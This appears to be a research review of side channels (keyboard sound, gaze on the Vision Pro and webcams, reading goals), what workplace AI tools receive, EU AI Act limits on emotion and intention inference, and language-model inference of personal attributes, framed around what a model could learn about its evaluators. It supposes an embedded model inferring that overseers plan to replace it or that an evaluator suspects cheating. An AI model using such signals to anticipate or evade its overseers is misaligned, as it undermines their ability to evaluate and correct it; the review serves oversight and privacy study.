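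Muting the microphone keeps all typing sounds out of the call, but a phone on the desk could still record them. The typist also has to remember to mute, and most of the people who contributed to HEAR had not known that sound could reveal what they typed. Noise suppression is automatic, but these experiments don't show how well it works against the attack, because Okada and colleagues switched it off in Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom. With it off, another participant in the call could generally recover text with a score of about 0.9 after 200 to 250 keystrokes. The researchers expect strong suppression to make the attack less practical and want it on by default for everyone, including users of free plans.

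Researchers have tried to hide the sound of typing with added noise or distortion, with mixed results. In 2018 Anand and Saxena tried masking typing in voice calls with white noise and with fake keystrokes. Harrison and colleagues report that the fake keystrokes worked better because software is now good at removing white noise. In 2017 Compagno and colleagues slightly distorted the sound whenever someone typed. This made a classifier no better than random guessing when it used one way of describing the sound, but barely affected results with another.

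A short recording can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When Okada and colleagues played a babble of voices at 60 decibels during a Google Meet call, the score was 0.230 after 200 keystrokes but 0.970 after 300, so in that test the noise only delayed the recovery by a few lines of text. The same babble prevented recovery through the microphone on the desk even after 400 keystrokes, and much quieter babble, at 50 decibels, was enough when the microphone was on the other side of a wall.

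A few fake keystrokes would probably not be enough to protect typed text. In Maurya's test, five false key sounds per hundred reduced exact sentence recovery with a language model only from 62.1% to 53.4%. Heavier masking might do more, but it would also annoy the other people on the call, so Harrison and colleagues suggest adding it only while someone is typing.

Typing style also affects how many keys can be recognised. Harrison and colleagues cite an experiment in which touch typing reduced the share of recognised keys from 64% to 40%, though the experiment predates the current models. Okada and colleagues suggest soft desk mats and pads under the laptop, but they did not measure the effect of either. Maurya doubts that giving a keyboard a different overall sound would help, because DECKER removes that kind of difference. A keyboard that resisted DECKER would need keys that all sound the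 same, which would be hard to build without making the keyboard worse to type on.

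## Recovering typed text from eye movements on the Apple Vision Pro

The Apple Vision Pro, a headset that displays apps in the space around its wearer, lets people type by looking at a key on a virtual keyboard and tapping thumb and finger together to press it. This makes no sound and needs very little hand movement, but *GAZEPLOIT* (Wang, Zhan et al., 2024) showed that another participant in a video call could work out much of the text from the eyes of the wearer's avatar.

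### How the avatar exposed the keys

Apple had treated eye movements as sensitive. The headset's system software processed the eye-tracking data and gave apps only the result. Apps also could not read the virtual keyboard. But because a headset hides the face, Apple replaced the camera picture in video calls with a Persona, a lifelike avatar that copies the wearer's expressions and eye movements. Zoom, Microsoft Teams and any website with permission to use the camera could display it. The avatar's face therefore showed much the same information as the gaze data Apple withheld from apps.

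Someone typing by gaze holds their eyes on a key long enough to press it (a fixation), then moves them quickly to the next one (a saccade). *Remote Keystroke Inference Attack by Gaze Estimation from Avatar Views*, by Wang, Dai and colleagues, reports that during typing the gaze also stays within a small area and moves in a regular rhythm, and the person blinks less. A neural network could use these signs to tell typing from other activities. The spread of gaze directions indicated where the virtual keyboard was, and each fixation then pointed to a key or one of its neighbours.

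### The experiment

Thirty people took part, in two overlapping groups. The 23 people in the first group each joined a Zoom meeting from the headset for about 16 minutes. They signed in to a test account with a password they had chosen, sent messages and changed a six-digit passcode. They also watched a video, chatted and played a game, so the software had to find the typing among other activities. The second group had 15 people, seven of them new, who each typed 15 seven-word sentences.

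The attack needed no earlier recordings of its target. After training on data from 18 other people, the network distinguished typing from everything else with 98.1% accuracy. Within the typing sessions, the software found 12,428 of the 12,839 real key presses, a recall of 96.8%. It also reported 2,039 presses that never happened, so 85.9% of the presses it reported were real (its precision).

The next step was to identify the keys. The table shows how often the correct character was among the software's best guesses.

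| What people typed | First guess | Within three guesses | Within five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 77.4% | 92.1% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 61.8% | 77.0% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 69.6% | 73.0% |

Five letters picked at random from 26 would include the right one 19% of the time, so the avatar's eye movements revealed a lot about what people typed. Most wrong guesses were keys close to the right one. Accuracy rose by around 10% over the first few sentences as people got used to typing with their eyes, which suggests that experienced users would be easier targets than most participants.

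### What the percentages mean for a password

As with keyboard sound, none of these figures is the share of passwords recovered. With a recall of 96.8%, and if misses are independent, the software would find all 12 key presses of a typical password only 68% of the time. At the measured rate of false detections, it would also add about two presses that never happened. Only about one 12-character password in ten would be detected with no missing or extra presses. A stricter threshold would have removed some of the false presses but missed more real ones.

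The 77% figure is for single characters, with five guesses allowed for each. On the same assumption, all 12 characters of the password would be among their five guesses about 4% of the time. The first guesses would all be correct about three times in a million.

Wang and colleagues calculate that the attack cuts the number of possibilities from 2.2 × 10¹⁴ to 390,000 for a random password of 8 letters and digits, and from 3.2 × 10²¹ to 240 million for one of 12. The reduced figures are 5⁸ and 5¹², so they hold only if the right character is among the five guesses every time. When that happens, the entropy of a 12-character password falls from 71 bits to 28, and an attacker with a stolen password database could finish the search almost instantly. In the other 96% of cases, the search would not find the password.

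Errors in the recovered passcodes do not appear to have been independent. If each digit independently had a 59.1% chance of being right, the software would recover about 4% of six-digit codes on the first attempt. It actually recovered 8.3% on the first attempt, 16.6% within four attempts and 25% within 32. These rates are rough because the participants used only 24 different passcodes. The researchers conclude that the attack "guarantees" access to a device or a financial app within hours. That is too strong, because the software failed to recover three-quarters of the codes within 32 attempts, and many systems lock after far fewer.

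The 92% figure for messages is an even weaker guide to how well the attack recovers random passwords, because a word list cannot help with those. For messages, the researchers compared the possible letters with a list of 10,000 common words. The software identified 858 of the 1,215 words it had separated correctly, after an average of 4.3 attempts. The word list also helped with double letters, which the attack tends to miss because the eyes don't move between the two presses. The software could match "beter" to "better", for example, and it recovered half of the words with repeated letters this way.

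### Apple's fix

The researchers told Apple about the attack in April 2024, and its security team reproduced it. MacRumors' *Apple Fixes Vision Pro Security Flaw That Could Expose What You Typed* (2024) reported that visionOS 1.3 fixed the flaw in July by suspending the Persona whenever the virtual keyboard is active. Apple's (2024) security notice, sent out with the update on 29 July, did not mention the flaw. Apple added it on 5 September, a week before the findings became widely known. The flaw's reference number is CVE-2024-40865, and the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), rates its severity as medium, at 5.3 out of 10. According to MacRumors, nobody had used the attack outside the laboratory.

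Apple's fix hides the wearer's avatar from the call during typing, which the German technology site heise called "rather brutal". It is still a better defence than most of those against keyboard sound, because it removes the signal instead of trying to mask it. Wang and colleagues had suggested hiding the avatar only for passwords and passcodes, but Apple's version also protects messages and web searches. They also suggested shuffling the keys, which would make gaze direction much less useful but would slow typing.

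To limit the damage after a leak, *VRSafe* (2026), a virtual keyboard for password entry, includes a way to detect attempts to log in with a password inferred from the victim's typing. This could help when hiding the avatar is not enough, for instance if the attacker is filming the wearer's hands.

### Why a laptop is different

An evaluator typing on a laptop doesn't select keys with her eyes. If she is a practised typist, she mostly watches the screen, where the text appears after she presses the keys. Her gaze may show which line she is working on, but it doesn't land on each letter in turn. Wang and colleagues make the same point about a 2022 study by Cazorla and colleagues, which tried to map gaze to the keys of a physical keyboard and required participants to look at the keyboard as they typed.

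What people look at when they type matters more than camera quality, because the attack on the Vision Pro also estimated gaze from a video image of a face. Someone who hunts for each key might therefore reveal more than a touch typist, although a webcam above the screen has a poor view of lowered eyes. On a video call, the sound of the keys is more likely to reveal what someone types, and a 2021 study that Wang and colleagues cite inferred keystrokes from shoulder movements.

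### What a reader is looking for

An overseer's gaze could still reveal something about why they are reading. An evaluator who suspects that a model cheated will probably read its transcript differently from a colleague who is only checking the formatting. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) found that software could distinguish people looking for specific information from people reading normally, often before they had finished the paragraph. The study did not test whether software could identify what they were looking for.

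In *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could infer from eye movements which question a reader was trying to answer. They used recordings of 180 people, made with a laboratory eye tracker, the EyeLink 1000 Plus. Each person received a question before reading a paragraph from a newspaper article. Given three possible questions, the best model chose the right one 49.3% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

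Most of that success came from locating the relevant part of the paragraph. The model was right 70.9% of the time when choosing between questions about different passages (chance was 55.3%), but only 57.3% of the time when the questions concerned the same passage (chance was about 50%). An observer with this equipment might therefore learn which part of a transcript worried the evaluator, but would find it much harder to work out why. Readers who spent more time on the relevant passage and less on the rest were easier to classify, so an efficient evaluator may reveal more than one who reads everything with equal care.

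Hadar and colleagues also tested a general-purpose language model, Gemini 3 Pro. They gave it the paragraph and a list of the words the reader's eyes had rested on, and it had to produce the reader's question. It generally did poorly without examples. When given ten, it did better than a version that wrote an arbitrary question without gaze data. This was true even on texts that were new to it, though its results on those were considerably weaker. This test is closer to what a deployed assistant might do than the keyboard studies, where language models only corrected text. But the ten examples included the right questions, and a laboratory instrument had already measured where the readers were looking.

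### The next action

Gaze also helps to predict physical actions, because people usually look at an object before they reach for it. *Gaze2HOI* (2026) uses first-person video to forecast what each hand will do next. It got the whole forecast right, including roughly where the action would end, in 82.3% of cases with gaze data and 72.7% without it, so most of the information was already in the video. The method needs a first-person camera and an eye tracker.

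Developers have good reasons to want this signal. *Eye Gaze as a Signal for Conveying User Attention in Contextual AI* (2025) proposes using gaze to tell an AI system continuously what its user is attending to, without the user saying so. Shops are interested too. In *An Eye-Tracking and Forecasting Experiment on Consumer Purchasing Decisions Through Product Reviews* (2026), Sarac, Atici and colleagues tracked the eyes of 128 people in a simulated online shop and combined the data with forecasting techniques to study what they bought. If users deliberately gave an assistant their gaze data so that it could help them, it could draw other conclusions from the same data without needing a side channel.

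### Personality

The evidence about personality is much weaker. In *Personality traits prediction based on eye movements while reading manga*, Wada (2025) recorded the eye movements of 51 students with a Tobii TX-300, another dedicated tracker, as they read a 13-page comic. Software then sorted each reader into a low, medium or high group for each of five traits. For extraversion, its F1 score was 0.49, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of a group's members that the software finds with the share of its guesses that are right. For agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, the software did no better than chance.

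Other studies differ on which traits gaze reveals. For *AI can see you*, Tsigeman, Zemliak and colleagues (2024) fitted 35 adolescents with head-mounted trackers in a museum. Wada reports that the researchers could predict four of the same five traits, with a precision of 34% to 48% where chance was 33%. Wada describes extraversion as the most consistent result across this research, but also cites a study of a shopping website in which extraversion was the only one of the five that software could not predict well. With such small samples and such different tasks, it would be unwise to infer an individual evaluator's personality from her gaze. EU employers would also face legal limits on some uses of biometric data.

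### How much a webcam can see

Many overseers have a webcam, though most do not work in front of a laboratory eye tracker. *A study on the impact of different components of a traditional...* (*IEEE Sensors Journal*, 2025) describes a system adapted to each user that could locate a person's gaze on a laptop screen to within 2.26 centimetres, compared with 3.42 for similar approaches. Even 2.26 centimetres covers several lines of ordinary text, so a webcam could often show which window or large block of text someone was looking at, but not which word. The reading model that Hadar and colleagues tested would probably fail with such data, because it relied mainly on the order in which people looked at particular words.

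Measured as an angle, webcam tracking is not much less accurate than some dedicated trackers. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, a webcam error of 2.26 centimetres is about 2.2 degrees. *Evaluating the Vergence-Accommodation Conflict in Gaze-Based 3D Target Selection* (2026) reports an accuracy of 1.2 to 1.8 degrees for the Meta Quest Pro headset's built-in tracker. But a headset's tracker, unlike a webcam, stays close to the eyes when the wearer turns or leans back.

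Some of the webcam's weakness also comes from the software. *Webcams as windows to the mind?* compared an infrared eye tracker with two ways of using webcams. WebGazer, an automatic program, was less accurate at detecting short, subtle effects. A manual method detected both large and small effects, as the infrared tracker did. Webcam video therefore contains more information about gaze than WebGazer extracted, and better software might recover some of it. Measuring blink rate, one of the three most useful measures in Wada's model of extraversion, doesn't require tracking where a person is looking.

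## Which signals workplace AI tools receive, and what EU law forbids them to infer

An embedded model receives webcam or microphone signals only if the surrounding software passes them on. A meeting app may send the sound of an evaluator's keyboard to everyone on the call but give its built-in assistant only a written transcript. In that case, the experiments on keyboard sound apply to the other participants but not to the assistant.

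### What reaches the model

Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Teams meetings, works from text. According to Microsoft's *Use Copilot without transcribing or recording a Teams meeting or call*, the software turns meeting audio into "speech-to-text data" in the language users select. The speech recogniser receives the sound of typing along with the voices, but it outputs words, so key presses ordinarily don't show up in the text the language model receives. The transcript does contain what people say aloud, including a password that one colleague reads out to another.

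Copilot can follow a Teams meeting even when transcription is off. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Transcription Behavior Changing for Teams Meetings* (2025) explains that Copilot then relies on an internal transcript, which persists while participants switch between the chat and other parts of the meeting window. An evaluator who finds no saved transcript therefore cannot conclude that Copilot received nothing. In a separate paper on managing transcripts, Microsoft describes how Copilot also integrates with Teams recordings, so an organisation that wants to keep audio from its AI tools has two settings to check.

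Other assistants process sound directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model that accepts text, audio, images and video and processes them with the same neural network. The speaker's tone of voice and the sound of typing near the microphone can reach the model because no transcription step discards them.

The table shows what common kinds of tool usually pass to a model. Products differ, and a vendor can change the design in an update.

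| Tool | What the model usually receives | What survives of timing, sound and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting assistant that uses a transcript | Words, speakers' names and approximate times | Rough timing of speech only |
| Voice assistant that processes audio directly | The sound itself, sometimes with video | Sound and its timing; gaze only if there is video of the face |
| Screen-reading agent | Screenshots | None directly, though the screen shows what the person has open |
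| Chat interface | The submitted message and any attachments | None, unless the user attaches a recording |
| Coding agent | Instructions, files and the output of commands | None, apart from times in logs |
| Model used as a grader | An answer or transcript, with scoring instructions | None from the overseer |

Screenshots are too infrequent to capture typing rhythm, because people usually press several keys between them. There is also little reason to infer text from typing rhythm when the text is visible on the screen. Password fields are an exception, because they normally show dots that reveal the password's length but not its characters.

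A chat app may record each key press, for instance to save a draft, but the model normally receives the message only once the user sends it, without the pauses and deleted words. Tools that suggest the next line of code or text are an exception, since they need the unfinished text to make a suggestion. An evaluator who types a candid comment in such an editor and then deletes it may already have sent it to a model.

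Graders receive the least physical information. They may run hours after the overseer has left, on text that another model produced. But they also read the scoring instructions, which the overseer wrote and which describe what the test rewards. Coding agents receive similar information, but they can also open files and run commands, and their permissions limit what they can find.

### No published case of a general-purpose model working alone

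No public study appears to show a general-purpose deployed model recovering typed text directly from raw sound, keystroke timing or gaze. In the published work, including Maurya's November 2026 thesis, a purpose-built system first recovers text from the signal, and the language model only corrects that text.

*Non-intrusive and Unconstrained Keystroke Inference in VR Platforms via Infrared Side Channel* (2024) describes the same division of labour in virtual reality. Its system, VRecKey, uses an infrared signal to reconstruct the path between the keys someone presses on a virtual keyboard. VRecKey then passes the recovered characters to ChatGPT, which checks whether they look like a password and corrects the spelling and grammar of ordinary words. The password check saves an eavesdropper from searching through everything the victim typed, but ChatGPT receives only the recovered text, not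 the infrared signal.

Hadar and colleagues ran the closest test of a general-purpose model on a physical signal, using Gemini 3 Pro. But they too gave the model words instead of the raw signal, and the task was not to recover typing.

Maurya adapted models trained on human speech to recognize keyboard sounds. These models resemble the listening part of a voice assistant more closely than a classifier built only for keys does. They performed substantially worse on audio from internet calls, though a specially designed final stage recovered much of the loss. This suggests that a model that handles speech well will not automatically recognize key presses well. The results are only indirect evidence about assistants such as GPT-4o, which learned from far more varied data.

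The lack of a positive result may only mean that few people have looked. In early 2025, Park and colleagues named multimodal models, which process several kinds of input, as a subject for future research. A well-designed experiment that found no ability would be reassuring, at least about the models it tested, but nobody seems to have published one either.

### What developers tell voice models not to infer

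Developers have paid more attention to what a model might infer from a voice. OpenAI distinguished three kinds of request and trained GPT-4o to treat each differently.

The first is speaker identification. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, although it could still identify a speaker from the words in a recording, for example if a colleague greeted them by name. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the deployed version refused 98%. The model was also supposed to attribute famous quotations, for example by naming Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recited the opening of the Gettysburg Address. The deployed version complied with 83% of such requests, up from 70% for the early version.

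OpenAI used the term "ungrounded inference" for conclusions about a speaker that sound alone cannot support, such as their intelligence, personality, occupation or political views. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse to make these inferences. For traits that sound might plausibly reveal, such as an accent, it was supposed to give a hedged answer, for example that the speaker sounds British based on the audio. Training raised the share of correct responses from 60% to 84%. That score combines the refusals with the hedged answers, so it does not separate the remaining errors into guesses the model should have refused to make and unnecessary refusals.

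All of these limit what the model tells a user. A model that refuses to name a speaker may still have recognised the voice, and the voice may still have affected its other answers. Never giving a model the audio is therefore a much stronger safeguard against it learning about its overseers than a rule about its answers.

The limits also leave out much of what an overseer might want to hide. OpenAI's outside testers explored emotional perception, among other subjects, but the card's examples of ungrounded inference include neither moods nor plans. The card also reports no test with keyboard sound. OpenAI converted many existing text tests into synthetic speech, and warned that such speech may not capture intonation, people talking over one another or background noise, which would include typing during a call.

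These scores describe a model from 2024 and don't measure how the several generations of models OpenAI has released since then respond to a voice. European Union law has clearly changed in that time, and an employer's freedom to use such inferences there now depends on the law as well as on what a developer has trained a model to refuse.

### Emotions and intentions in the EU AI Act

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer "emotions or intentions" from a person's biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that "infer emotions" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not mention intentions, which matters because an evaluator's plan to withdraw a model is an intention rather than an emotion such as irritation.

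Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum argues in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that it seems not to, because neither the article nor the recital that explains it mentions them. Its example is software that uses an employee's face on video calls to detect that she means to resign. The law firm Freshfields argues that the ban does cover intentions, citing paragraph 245 of the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines.

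In *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions". The Dutch data protection authority interprets it the same way, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The Commission's position is fairly clear, but its reasoning is thin. It wants the ban to match the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, but it does not explain why legislators would have named intentions in the definition and left them out of the ban. A court could treat that omission as deliberate.

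The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the matter because they are non-binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The Commission has not defined "intention" either. Its closest example in 2025 was a system that infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent, which mixes an emotion with a prediction. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have the same weakness. They classify police body cameras that assess whether someone is likely to start a fight as emotion recognition, because the software infers anger. Neither document gives an example of a calm, considered plan, which is the kind of intention an AI developer would most want to keep from its models.

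### Typing rhythm is covered, but written words are not

The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which the Commission interprets to include keystrokes, eye tracking and heartbeats. It therefore covers software that infers emotions from the way a person types, but not software that infers them from written text, because the content and tone of writing are not biometric data.

EU law forbids an employer's system to detect an evaluator's annoyance after a day of failed tests from the rhythm of her typing. The ban does not cover detecting it from her comment "I have now wasted an entire afternoon on this", although the comment is far better evidence.

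The same distinction probably applies to meeting assistants. An assistant that infers anger from voices uses biometric data, and the Commission lists monitoring the emotional tone of a team's video calls among the prohibited uses. Whether the ban applies could well depend on whether the vendor gives the assistant sound or only a transcript. The status of transcripts is less certain, though, because the Commission's example of permitted text analysis concerns an article.

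Eye tracking can also be legal. In the Commission's example, a university may track students' gaze during an online exam to see whether they are using forbidden material, as long as the software does not also detect anxiety or other emotions. By analogy, software could legally record which part of a transcript an evaluator was reading. It is less clear whether the software could also legally infer what she was looking for, because a reader's goal might count as an intention.

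The definition of biometric data is in dispute. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the Commission applies the Act's version to its ban on inferring emotions at work. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under the Act's recital 14, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. Under the GDPR's narrower definition, a system that measured an evaluator's typing speed precisely enough to guess her mood but not to identify her might escape the ban.

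### Exceptions and later deadlines

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to cover virtual workplaces, contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants, so an evaluator who works from home on a short contract has the same protection as a permanent employee. The ban does not protect customers, so a call centre may use AI to detect anger in a caller's voice but not in the employee's.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. According to the Commission, the medical exception covers, for example, certified medical devices and help for people with autism, but not general monitoring of stress, burnout or job satisfaction. The safety exception covers the protection of life and health, so an AI company could not use it to monitor its staff's emotions to prevent theft or fraud. The Commission also permits emotion recognition for personal training if the results never reach the human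 resources department and do not affect the person's job.

Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. The ban would therefore not cover software that inferred from typing that an evaluator was tired, though it would normally cover software that inferred boredom. Tiredness and boredom may look much alike in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly notes that pain or fatigue in a facial expression is easy to mistake for an emotion.

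The Act classes emotion recognition that it does not ban as "high-risk", which places extra duties on those who supply or use a system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* lists emotion recognition among the uses affected.

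The delay makes the dispute over intentions more important. If the Commission is right, inferring an employee's intentions from her face or typing is already illegal. Under the narrower interpretation, the practice is legal under the Act, and most of the duties the Act attaches to it will not apply for another year.

The EU AI Act's transparency rules did take effect on time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that they have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's summary, organisations must now tell people when they are being exposed to emotion recognition. Telling them does not make a banned use lawful, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out for workplaces.

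The postponed category also includes some systems that identify people by their typing. In its 2026 draft, the Commission gives the example of finding the author of a fraudulent message by comparing its typing rhythm with stored samples. This is remote identification, because the typist takes no active part in it. Checking at login that a user is who she claims to be is verification, which falls outside the high-risk category.

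### What the rule leaves untouched

These provisions restrict only particular inferences, which do not include recovering what someone typed. A system that reconstructed a password from keyboard sound would not be inferring an emotion or an intention. Other laws, such as those on computer misuse, may apply. Guessing someone's age or gender from their keystrokes is also outside the high-risk rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. A separate ban covers using biometric data to infer a few sensitive facts, including political opinions and trade union membership.

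The rules also depend heavily on purpose. They bind the companies that supply and use AI systems, and they were written for products that someone designs or uses to read emotions. An embedded model might do this without being asked, for instance by detecting impatience in an evaluator's voice and shortening its answers. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that is mainly meant to transcribe meetings but can also infer emotions. In a footnote to its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that for a product going on sale, the ability to infer emotions may be enough for the ban to apply. Taken literally, that could include almost any assistant that processes voices directly, so the Commission probably did not intend the footnote to apply that broadly.

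Under the 2026 draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider has stated. Hogan Lovells warns that a general-purpose system may count as high-risk unless its documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses. This gives developers a reason to write more restrictions into their terms. The restrictions may well discourage employers from using a model to read emotions, but they do not change what the model can infer.

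The largest gap in the emotion-recognition rules is text, which every tool in the table can receive. If a workplace assistant read months of comments and concluded that its overseers were planning to replace it, the rules would not apply, because it would have inferred an intention without using biometric data. The GDPR still might apply, since the Future of Privacy Forum notes in the opening post of its series that a system outside the Act's prohibitions can be unlawful under other legislation. Member states can also give workers stronger protection.

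## Predicting personal attributes from ordinary text

Attribute inference means using what people write to predict personal facts they did not state, such as their location or income. Researchers used to do this with classifiers trained for one or two traits, often age and gender. General-purpose language models can attempt it without special training.

### Reddit profiles in 2023

Most current work builds on *Beyond Memorization*, a 2023 study by Staab, Vero and colleagues that appeared at ICLR in 2024. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine language models to infer each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income, allowing three guesses for each.

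The answers treated as correct came from two members of the research team who read the Reddit profiles and recorded what they could infer. Nobody asked the users themselves. The two also recorded how certain they were of each fact and how hard it was to infer. They could see which forum a comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models had only the text. When both people labelled the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of 246 facts.

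GPT-4, the best of the nine models, matched the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was correct 97.8% of the time for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income. A guess of a specific age counted as correct if it was within five years of the human label.

The labelling took people 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. However, GPT-4 handled eight requests at once, and might have been only about 30 times faster if it had handled them one at a time.

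In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about a nasty intersection: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 named the city as Melbourne, which is particularly associated with hook turns (right turns made from the left-hand side of the road).

A few such clues can reveal a writer's probable city even if the writer never names it. If one user in a hundred on a forum lives in Melbourne, and people there mention hook turns 200 times as often as everyone else, a comment about hook turns raises the odds that its writer lives in Melbourne from 1:99 to 200:99, or about 67%. If the writer also mentions "the footy", which people in Melbourne do five times as often, the odds rise to 1,000:99, or 91%, assuming the two clues are independent.

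A chatbot can also ask questions to get clues about a user's personal attributes. Staab and colleagues simulated conversations in which GPT-4 tried to learn a user's location, age and sex without appearing to. Another copy of GPT-4 played the user and was instructed not to reveal this information. The first copy guessed correctly 59.2% of the time.

### What the 85% leaves out

The headline figure covers only facts that a human reader had worked out. There were 4,160 possible facts, eight for each of 520 people, and the readers were at least fairly certain of 1,066, about a quarter. GPT-4 agreed with the readers on about 910 of those, fewer than two per person. Nobody could check its guesses about the other 3,094.

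The researchers also limited the comments to 381 forums where people were likely to reveal such facts, many of them devoted to a single city or state. Because readers inferred the labels from the comments, a model's wrong conclusion counted as correct if the reader had drawn it too.

The Reddit results do not include a comparison with always guessing the most common answer. This omission matters for sex, which has two options, but much less for location, which has thousands. In a separate test, the same team gave GPT-4 100 tweets from each of 1,900 people, drawn from a collection with equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4 identified the author's gender 90.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

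The Reddit comments might also have been in the models' training data. To check, Staab and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and prompted them to complete the text. The models reproduced very little except web addresses, well-known jokes and other widely copied text, though the team could not run the check on Anthropic's models. Word-for-word memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, but a model could still have learned a fact about a commenter without being able to reproduce the comment.

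### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The team kept the Reddit data private to protect the people in it and released 525 synthetic examples instead. Because the real data is private, later researchers have mostly tested models on invented people. Another synthetic dataset, SynthPAI, comes from *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko et al., 2024). It contains Reddit-style comments written by language models playing 300 made-up people.

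Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested models on both collections in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. GPT-4o was correct about 71% of the time on each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 68%. GPT-4 had scored 73.7% on the first collection in 2023, but it was also shown the question that each comment answered.

The lack of progress is some evidence against contamination, since models that had learned the published answers should have scored higher. It may also mean that many of the examples contain too little information to determine the answer. Model size does not reliably predict performance either. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

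People reveal more when the conversation is about their own lives. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 chats from profiles in a US health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and was told to treat personal information as private, but 33% to 41% of each 21-item profile could still be recovered from the chat alone. When the inferring model answered, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. The exposure was not concentrated in the longer chats.

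In synthetic conversations, a language model playing a nurse from Ohio may include exactly the clues that another language model associates with Ohio nurses, which real nurses do less reliably. This problem is harder to rule out than memorisation.

### Real conversations and the commonest answer

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, 7,481 real conversations between people and language models and asked it to choose each user's traits from a list. The users had described themselves to the researchers who collected the data. The table compares Kimi's scores with those from always choosing the most common answer. The scores are a form of F1 and can be read much like accuracy.

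| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |

Kimi did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of the seven traits. For ethnicity, it scored 68.4%, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 73.2%. Kimi also guessed too often that users were male, aged 18 to 34 and native speakers of English.

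This strongly supports the objection that models often just follow base rates, at least when they have only one conversation to go on. The conditions were also harder than in 2023 because the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs. An embedded model with access to months of an evaluator's comments would have much more text than a single conversation, and perhaps more than the Reddit profiles, the longest of which ran to about four and a half pages.

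People write less about their homes and families when they prompt a chatbot for work. The closest test of inference from such prompts is *ProfiLLM* (2025), which uses people's prompts to estimate how much they know about IT security. Its errors were similar for real and simulated users, but the only real users were five graduate engineering students. A model could plausibly infer expertise from work prompts, since it is hard to ask a technical question without showing how much one knows.

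Personality is harder to predict. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared models' guesses from 555 interviews with the participants' questionnaire scores. The strongest correlation was 0.27, or about 7% of the variation between people. The models gave much the same answers when asked again, so a consistent guess can still be inaccurate.

Models can also infer more about users than the evidence supports. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models for this error, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and warns that models' own checks on their guesses are misleading. A wrong guess can still matter to an evaluator if the model acts on it, for instance by simplifying its answers for a user it mistakes for a beginner.

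### What a model represents about its user

A model might infer a user's attributes without stating them. To look for such inferences, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 Chat. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probes predicted the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy.

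Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out that Llama internally represents the user's traits. A basic classifier that used only short sequences from the conversations, and nothing from inside Llama, was right 92% to 98% of the time. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the trait, so it could be identified from the wording alone.

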